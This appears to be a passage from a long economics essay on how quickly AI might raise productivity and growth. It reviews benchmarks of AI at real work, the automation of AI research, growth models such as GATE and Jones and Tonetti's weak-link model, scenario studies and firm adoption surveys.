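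But high benchmark scores have not yet translated into competence at whole jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of the Capabilities Index, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch is only one employer, though, and a demanding one, and its tasks require more judgement than much office work.

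In a test of simulated nine-hour workdays, the best model scored similarly, but the gaps between models were much larger. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days successfully and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Completing a whole day is a strict test because small error rates add up. If a day consisted of nine separate duties and a worker got each one right 96% of the time, only 69% of days would be free of mistakes. A firm could accept that error rate in some jobs, but not in those where a single mistake is expensive and hard to notice.

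### Letting AI reorganise the firm, or replacing the firm

Some firms would have to reorganise even if AI were excellent, like the retailer whose stockroom couldn't see the AI's recommendations. But AI might do much of that reorganising. An AI agent could find out that the stockroom needs the recommendations, then write and test software to send them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects other constraints to limit AI heavily at first. He expects AI to get around more of them over time, though not all.

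The extra output would still be a reorganisation gain, but it would arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on what the firm was waiting for. Suppose a firm needs two years to design a reorganisation and write the software, then three years for trials, retraining and regulatory approval. AI that did the design and software in a week would cut the total from five years to about three. Faster design would not have shortened the years Siemens spent checking its dial-adjusting software, though software that made fewer mistakes probably would have.

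Competition can force changes that managers would prefer to avoid. Growiec and Prettner argue that firms may want to keep people in charge of important decisions but lose business to rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Some of those rivals may be new firms, which have few existing processes to replace but still need time to grow. If an insurer built around AI started with 1% of the market and doubled its share every year, it would take six years to reach 64%. That would be very fast for an insurer but slow compared with AI development, since Anthropic and OpenAI release better models every few months.

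New firms can do this more easily in some industries than in others. A software company needs few permits and can reach customers anywhere, while a hospital needs buildings, licences and doctors before it can open. Kan and colleagues already see AI affecting the economy very unevenly and expect the effects to become more uneven. They designed their benchmark around fields where they think the best models will matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and left out government and real estate.

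This claim has the least direct evidence of the four. An AI agent can write a good plan for a firm without persuading anyone to follow it, and there are still no examples of AI-built firms taking over a large industry.

### AI that does AI research

Aschenbrenner argued in the same series of essays that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which would speed up the other developments in the argument. Growiec and Prettner likewise say that economists who model AI as gradually taking over tasks will find only limited growth unless they include its use in research, where better AI helps make still better AI.

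AI researchers write code and run experiments, and they also decide which experiments are worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure the ability to make that choice, often called "research taste", separately from programming. They wrote eight open-ended tasks and keep them secret so that models cannot learn the answers. In an example of the same type, the researcher gets 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will train the best small language model.

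The researcher, either an AI model or a human expert, proposes an experiment in words. A separate AI programmer, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, and the researcher then proposes the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a powerful Nvidia H100 chip within 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task without AI advice, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

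The main measure is how much computing a researcher, whether an expert or a model, needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

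The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours, the leading models' results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. AI has quickly become better at reaching a good answer with few experiments, but its final answers have kept improving at the same pace. The 3-month figure is therefore the relevant one for saving computing, while the 14.6-month figure matters more if the goal is to find better methods than people can.

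Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions to look for new ideas. It found none with a truly invented component, and most of the better submissions combined already published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of invention may be due as much to the 40-hour tasks as to the limits of AI.

The tasks are also easier than real AI research because each comes with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers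 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

Faster research may not lead to ever faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn apply a condition from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. For progress to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the Capabilities Index has to raise the effective amount of research by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the increase at about 9%, without counting research taste. On TasteVal, each extra point on the index has recently made experiments about 16% more productive.

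Adding the two effects can take AI past the threshold, but only part of the 16% counts, because research budgets also pay for things other than experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI runs the whole laboratory, progress would sustain itself under most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The result therefore depends on AI companies completely reorganising their own research. They may do this sooner than most firms, since they build the tools and know them best.

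Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculations assume that performance on small tasks using one chip indicates how quickly AI is improving at research that uses thousands of chips.

People who expect very capable AI disagree about how soon it will come. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would surpass every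 human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel's forecast and Erdil's median could both turn out right, because AI could match every expert in 2030 and still leave a great deal of work to automate. But Patel and Erdil clearly disagree about the speed of AI research itself. Mathematics supports Patel only in part, because a computer can check a proof within minutes, while a new way to train AI may take months of expensive computing to test.

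### From investment to output and back

Erdil helped build Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the feedback loop through which AI and the economy could drive each other's growth. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between current consumption and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time.

1. The planner invests in chips, chip factories and data centres, and in research on hardware and software.
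2. This investment produces effective compute. As an invented example, suppose spending on chips rises by 50%, each dollar buys 30% more computing, and new algorithms need only a third as many calculations. Effective compute from the year's purchases is then 1.5 × 1.3 × 3, or nearly six times as high as the year before.
3. Some of the effective compute trains AI models and the rest runs them. More of it lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and puts more "digital workers" on each task that AI can already do.
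4. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output. The user of the model can assume that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they stop working for good.
5. Part of the larger output pays for new investment in AI, which is now more rewarding because AI can do more.

Growth can accelerate because each round makes the next one larger. GATE also includes forces that slow growth, such as limits on energy and tasks that hold back the rest of production. In an optional setting, the planner doesn't know how much computing it will take to automate more work and may invest less.

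Adjustment costs also slow the gains by making it more expensive to expand capital quickly, such as when everyone wants transformers and electricians at once. Suppose that adding *x* billion dollars' worth of data centres in a year costs an extra *x*²/100 billion. Building $100 billion worth in one year then costs $200 billion, while spreading the same construction evenly over four years costs $125 billion. Even a planner who expects huge returns from AI will therefore build over several years, so automation and output rise more gradually.

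These costs apply to both computing equipment and other capital. They cover the difficulty of building things but leave out the years a firm may spend finding a better way to organise its work. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do follows from effective compute by a simple rule, and the list of tasks is fixed. The GATE paper lists both simplifications among the model's limits. The model can therefore help work out what would follow if the performance reading were right, but it can't show whether firms would put capable AI to work as quickly as the model assumes.

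### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of AI separately from its capability. Coyle criticised its scenarios, which Anthropic's research institute published in September. "Cognitive work" here means the work of management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employ 62% of American workers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
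|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Share of cognitive work automated | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

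The two shares of cognitive work follow from Korinek and colleagues' other assumptions. In the middle scenario, for example, AI can do 30% of all tasks, and people use it for 40% of those. That is 12% of all tasks, or 19% of cognitive work. AI does three-quarters of this alone, or 14% of cognitive work. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) says that AI can do half of all knowledge work in this scenario. That is also correct, but it assumes people use AI for every task it can do.

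The values for 2030 are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them and say the scenarios are not predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The typical respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Putting the respondents' answers into the model gives a median GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the middle scenario, but this result rests on public expectations, which may be wrong.

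Faster research contributes very little to any of the three. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of productive ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take time to add up. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound. Their model leaves out some ways research could speed up automation, and any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the capability they assume.

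We can use their model to see how much depends on capability and how much on use. Leaving aside new ideas, AI raises total factor productivity by approximately

*labour's share of income × share of tasks within reach × how often people use AI × gain per task*

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of tasks and that people used it for 10% of those. Their extreme scenario starts with a gain per task of 0.45. The gain is expressed as a logarithm, so the 123% in the table below corresponds to 0.8. Labour's share is 0.6. The table combines today's values with those for 2030.

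| Rise in total factor productivity | AI as capable as in mid-2026 | AI as capable as in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI for 10% of the tasks it can do | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| People use AI for 60% of the tasks it can do | 2.3% | 14.4% |

(The full model gives 13.4% for the last figure. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in more capital.)

Better AI raises productivity by only 2.4% if people use it no more widely than they do now. Wider use of today's AI raises it by about the same amount. Most of the gain in the extreme scenario comes from combining better AI with wider use.

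The model doesn't explain why use would rise from 10% to 60% in three and a half years. If AI workers fit existing jobs, firms might simply hire them as they become good and cheap enough, but 60% by 2030 is much harder to believe if every firm has to redesign its work first. Korinek and colleagues note that most technologies have spread far more slowly. The model's three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and hardly separate before 2027, so GDP figures from 2026 can't show which is closest to the truth.

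## How tasks that machines cannot do limit the gains from better machines

Korinek and colleagues had to assume how many tasks AI can do and how often people use it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how output changes when machines keep improving at some tasks and people still have to do the rest. Their position lies between the two readings because they attribute most past productivity growth to better machines but expect AI to speed up growth only slowly.

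Better machines can raise output only so far because production has "weak links", essential tasks that limit total output however well the other tasks are done. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the computer as an example. Each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than a computer user of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

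### How much unlimited software would add

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production consists of a fixed set of tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

*Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + pᵢLᵢ*

Here *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, *Kᵢ* is the capital used for it and *Lᵢ* is the labour. The terms *mᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the productivity of machines and of people at that task. Because the two parts simply add up, a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Total output combines all the tasks:

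*Y = Z × [Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

The weights *αᵢ* reflect each task's importance, and *Z* covers other influences on productivity, such as better quality. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is one half and coding becomes 10% cheaper relative to other tasks, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the others, so coding's share of their spending falls. Jones and Tonetti assume that *σ* is below 1, which makes every task essential.

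The formula is simplest when *σ* is one half:

*Y = Z / Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ)*

Suppose production needs only design and assembly, with equal weights, and that output is 1 when the economy does one unit of each. Ten times as much design raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even unlimited design would raise it only to 2, and any further increase would require more assembly.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If machines could supply it without limit, its term would vanish from the sum and output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 2%. For tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP and any *σ* below 1, the factor is

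*(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

| Rise in GDP if machines did these tasks without limit | *σ* = 0.2 | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Tasks worth a third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Tasks worth half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

In March 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.3 for *σ* and counted all cognitive work as a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones that counts cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs. In that calculation, replacing all cognitive labour also raises GDP by 19%, which matches the table's figure for a *σ* of 0.2.

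These results depend heavily on *σ*, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which in their model is an upper limit for *σ*. They also note that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power has grown enormously, so we would expect the share to fall if *σ* is below 1. The earlier rise suggests that the share can grow for a while when computers take over new tasks.

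The figures in the table also assume that nothing else changes, so people who lose their work to machines do no other work. In the claims office, instant drafting raised output per hour by 43% because the clerks spent the saved hours on other claims. Suppose machines took over all cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, and everyone who used to do it moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well. With a *σ* of 0.3, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Retraining so many people would take years, so 19% describes the immediate effect better than the final one.

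Failures in weak-link tasks can also cut output sharply. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports Jones and Tonetti's results for tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive initially cuts output by 68%. The loss again depends on *σ*. The formula gives 68% when *σ* is 0.2 but 8% when it is 0.5. Neely's example of such a failure is a faulty router at a single radio facility in Arkansas, which led to a nationwide halt to flights in November 2026.

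### Why better machines have to take over more tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the model to divide up past growth in total factor productivity:

*growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (growth in machine productivity − growth in labour productivity)*

"Labour productivity" here means how good people are at a task without machines, not output per hour in the whole economy. "General improvement" is the growth of *Z* plus the rate at which people get better at their tasks. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the equation is roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

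Machines therefore improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined separately. They illustrate the near-zero figure for general improvement with graduates working without computers, who are probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than graduates were in 1950.

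Firms replace a person with a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the person, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. Suppose both cost $100 for a certain job when the firm switches. If the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year, the job costs $48 twenty years later. The $52 saving comes entirely from the machine's later improvement, but the firm would not have received it without switching. As in the claims office, the two changes produce the gain jointly, and the share credited to each depends on the accounting method.

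Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly after 1950 but had never taken over another task from people. Business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which would have risen by about 12% by 2023 instead of about 140%.

The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of total costs. Making them even cheaper would have saved almost nothing, and the cost of the tasks people do would have remained. In the model, better machines therefore bring gains mainly when they take over more tasks.

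The computer industry's growth depended less on automating new tasks. If its set of automated tasks had been frozen in 1987, it would have lost at least 20% of its productivity growth up to 2017, compared with 57% for motor vehicles. General improvement, which includes better products, may account for as much as 9 of the industry's 12.8 percentage points of annual growth. An industry whose product improves that quickly can grow fast without automating many more tasks. But most of the economy consists of industries that buy computers, and their growth depended more on automating new tasks.

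### Using ChatGPT to measure automation

No official statistics record what share of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They call this measurement "heroic".

For the car industry, they asked for a list of 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, such as attaching tyres and installing windscreens. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, this method puts the automated share of tasks at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

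It is hard to check an estimate of how far car makers had automated windscreen installation in 1957. The prompts also contain at least one mistake. In the prompt about cars, Jones and Tonetti ask ChatGPT to allow for the fraction of farms that had automated each task, a phrase presumably left over from their work on agriculture. They plan to refine the prompts and repeat the exercise many times to estimate the margin of error.

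The results are sensitive to the estimated rate of automation. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. General improvement could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth, which would leave little reason to credit machines. The choice of *σ* matters less here. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the 87% to 57%.

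Jones and Tonetti's own estimate has also changed. At a seminar in February, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

The accounting also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the remaining human tasks. The more labour a task uses, the more people its automation frees for other work, and the more of past growth automation can explain.

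Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess and complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. AI that writes software fits this pattern, because programming takes people a lot of time. But firms also automate small tasks because machines do them well, such as adding up a shop bill. If most automation were like that, Jones and Tonetti would be overestimating how much machines contribute.

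### Two projections

To study the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which leads to more output and more ideas.

They make two projections. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do.

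| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | Slow projection | Fast projection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after many decades | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the slow projection, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. In revised figures that Jones presented in May 2026, the slow projection rose by about a tenth of a point and the fast one rose much more. Growth in the fast projection now reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the latest version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November,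 still with the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

The fast projection starts around 2020, and growth has not followed it so far. It shows how slowly growth would take off even under extreme assumptions, but it is little help in predicting when AI will have its effect.

Growth in the distant future depends on whether people must always do some tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow projection, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth which one was coming.

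Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test for whether growth can explode in the case between these two, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it:

*Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output*

Growth explodes if *Φ* is above 1. In the slow projection, *Φ* is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1. The full model gives 0.95, and growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year. If the automation rate were 2% instead of 1.7%, *Φ* would be 1.12 and growth would explode. If the automation rate were half ChatGPT's estimate, *Φ* would be 0.57, and by the same reasoning growth would settle at about 1.3%. The far end of the slow projection therefore deserves little confidence.

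Other models give much faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the GATE model may exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks. Jones also co-authored Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, and only the extreme one reaches double-digit growth. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's essay.

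### Conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

They recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then calculating the growth rate. Doubling incomes in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable for a rich country. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

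Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that it would happen in practice only if five conditions all held:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
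5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition involves weak links. Moll and Imas, like Coyle, expect spending to shift towards whatever stays scarce, such as some physical inputs, "messy jobs" and "relational goods". As it shifts, rapid growth in the automated part of the economy adds less and less to total growth.

Double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The true chance could be a good deal higher because the conditions are related. AI that could automate research, for example, could probably automate many other jobs too.

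Moll has also bet on the outcome. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people who expect faster growth, including the philosopher William MacAskill. Moll's side loses if American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those stakes, the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%. Growth of 12% would contradict Moll and Imas's forecast, but Moll would still win the bet.

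### A bottleneck that AI creates

AI can also create more work at a weak link. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that people have to check what AI produces, which was much less of a problem with earlier software. Spreadsheets could pass on wrong numbers and search engines could return irrelevant sources, but they did not invent arithmetic or sources. AI's mistakes can look right, so the person checking its output needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace.

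Frey calls this cost the "verification tax". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, filed a court motion with fabricated citations, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did. Frey expects the cost of mistakes to rise as AI agents begin to move money and change code by themselves.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a bottleneck in software development. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. Code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

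Suppose a team writes 80 code changes a week, each change takes one hour to review, and the reviewers have 100 hours a week. AI doubles the number of changes to 160, but each now takes 1.1 hours to review. The reviewers can approve only about 91 a week, so finished work rises by 14%.

More reliable AI would shorten the reviews, and AI could do some of the reviewing. Frey argues that better models are not enough, because courts, insurers and regulators also have to decide when to trust AI's work. A federal judge in Texas, for instance, requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. Reviews may therefore get shorter long before the requirement that a person do them is dropped.

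### Could AI remove the weak links?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's model for measuring past automation but doubts that it captures what AI may change.

One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas investors have a strong reason to direct research at bottlenecks. If a shortage of electricians becomes the main obstacle to building data centres, electricians' wages rise, and a robot that can wire a building becomes more profitable to develop.

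That incentive also existed throughout the twentieth century, yet machines took over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, if ChatGPT's estimates are right. Coey's objection therefore matters most if AI makes researchers much better at removing bottlenecks than earlier inventors were. Coey thinks it may, because AI can help researchers search earlier work and choose promising experiments. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development.

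Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the equation for each task:

*Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + pᵢLᵢ + dᵢDᵢ*

*Dᵢ* is the number of digital workers on a task and *dᵢ* is how productive they are. Like the machines in the bakery example, digital workers could remove the main limit on growth, the slow increase in human labour.

Running more copies of a digital worker helps only with tasks it can do. A chatbot cannot rewire a house, so its *dᵢ* for that task is zero however many copies run. In Jones's calculation, even unlimited cognitive labour raised GDP by only 19%. Digital workers would add more if the people they displaced moved into jobs that software cannot do, and far more if robots could do those jobs.

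Bayesian Investor expects such robots to arrive around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes almost all of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when the robots will arrive, and objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Even if the robots arrive on time, other weak links would remain, and Bayesian Investor thinks energy is a likely one.

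Finally, Coey points out that people often use AI to do a task better. In the model, either a machine or a person does the whole task, so a better computer cannot make anyone more productive at a human task. The model therefore leaves out cases such as an electrician who finds a fault sooner with an AI assistant, although such help could strengthen the weak links without replacing anyone. Coey admits that suggesting extensions like these is far easier than building them into a working model.

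### Tasks without firms

Jones and Tonetti's model contains tasks but no separate firms, departments or factory layouts. All tasks are essential, and the list of tasks never changes. In the claims office, the largest saving came from dropping hand-offs between desks. In the model, a hand-off would be a permanent task that managers could not remove, although a machine might do it faster. The model therefore exaggerates how much a bottleneck limits output when firms can rearrange their work to avoid it.

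*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, brings firms into the analysis by including the fixed cost of adapting AI to a task, which a large firm can spread over more work. Suppose adapting a camera system to inspect parts costs $1 million and saves $20,000 a year for each inspector it replaces. A factory with 100 inspectors recovers the cost in six months, but one with 5 needs ten years. Lashkari and colleagues project that automation by computer vision will reach 23% of American firms by 2035, and that those firms will employ 60% of workers.

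EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes work by Imas and co-authors that separates AI's skill at single tasks from its ability to coordinate work within a firm. They expect better task skills to change wages and prices gradually. But once AI agents can coordinate well enough, employment and firm size could change abruptly, a jump that a model made up only of tasks cannot show.

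Because firms are missing from Jones and Tonetti's accounts, the 87% is compatible with either large or small gains from reorganisation. It measures what the economy would have lost without automation, that is, if machines had never taken over new tasks. If a factory moves its machines closer together and each one produces 20% more, the accounts record the gain as better machines or as general improvement, although the machines are the same. A firm may also have to rebuild its production line before a machine can take over a task, and the accounts do not record that work separately.

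## Whether AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers

Jones and Tonetti project AI's effects from seventy years of earlier automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Such comparisons are more convincing if AI has the three properties in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement, and further innovation in the sectors that use it. The OECD's 2025 working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reviewed the early evidence and found that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, appears to have all three. The evidence is strong for continuing improvement. It is weaker for wide use, because many firms use AI only a little, and weaker still for innovation outside the software industry.

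### How widely firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share on this broader question rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026. The jump from about 10% to 17.3% reflects the change in the question rather than a sudden rise in AI use.

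Other sources give much higher figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census survey with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and data from Ramp, which handles other firms' payments. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Baily and colleagues cite results for the last quarter of 2025 from the polling company Gallup, which surveys employees.

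| Source | Period | Who counts as a user | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | American firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Four-country executive survey | Published February 2026 | Firms that actively use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
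| Gallup | October–December 2025 | American employees who had used AI at work | 50% |
| Gallup | October–December 2025 | American employees who used AI at work every day | 13% |

Firm size explains much of the gap. The Census Bureau counts a café with three staff and a bank with thousands as one business each, and most businesses are small. A chart of the October data in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows AI use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's customers are not a random sample either, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses". Ramp's data also miss firms whose staff use only free chatbots.

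Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether they count firms or workers. Suppose a town has 90 shops with 5 staff each and 10 factories with 200 each. If 9 shops and 5 factories use AI, only 14% of the town's firms use it, but those firms employ 43% of its workers. Real figures differ in the same direction. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article on the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports a Census working paper in which 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

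None of these figures measures how much work people do with AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the executives they surveyed used it regularly, but executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Use also varies greatly between industries. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector, which includes software, mentioned AI skills, according to figures that Baily and colleagues cite. The average for all sectors was 7%.

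*Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) argues that a technology can have many uses without much of the economy relying on it. It cites a survey covering 2017, in which fewer than 3% of American firms were using or testing any one type of AI. It also cites Prytkova's analysis of how industries use different digital technologies. From 1977–1990 to 2005–2020, AI gained links to more new industries than any other technology in the analysis, but its average link was the weakest. The adoption figures are badly out of date, but the distinction still matters because AI now has uses in almost every industry, while daily use remains uncommon.

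### Improvement and further innovation

AI easily passes the test of continuing improvement, since its capability keeps rising and the cost of a given capability keeps falling. In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova thought its progress was slower and more uneven than people expected, but the models released since then have made that judgement out of date.

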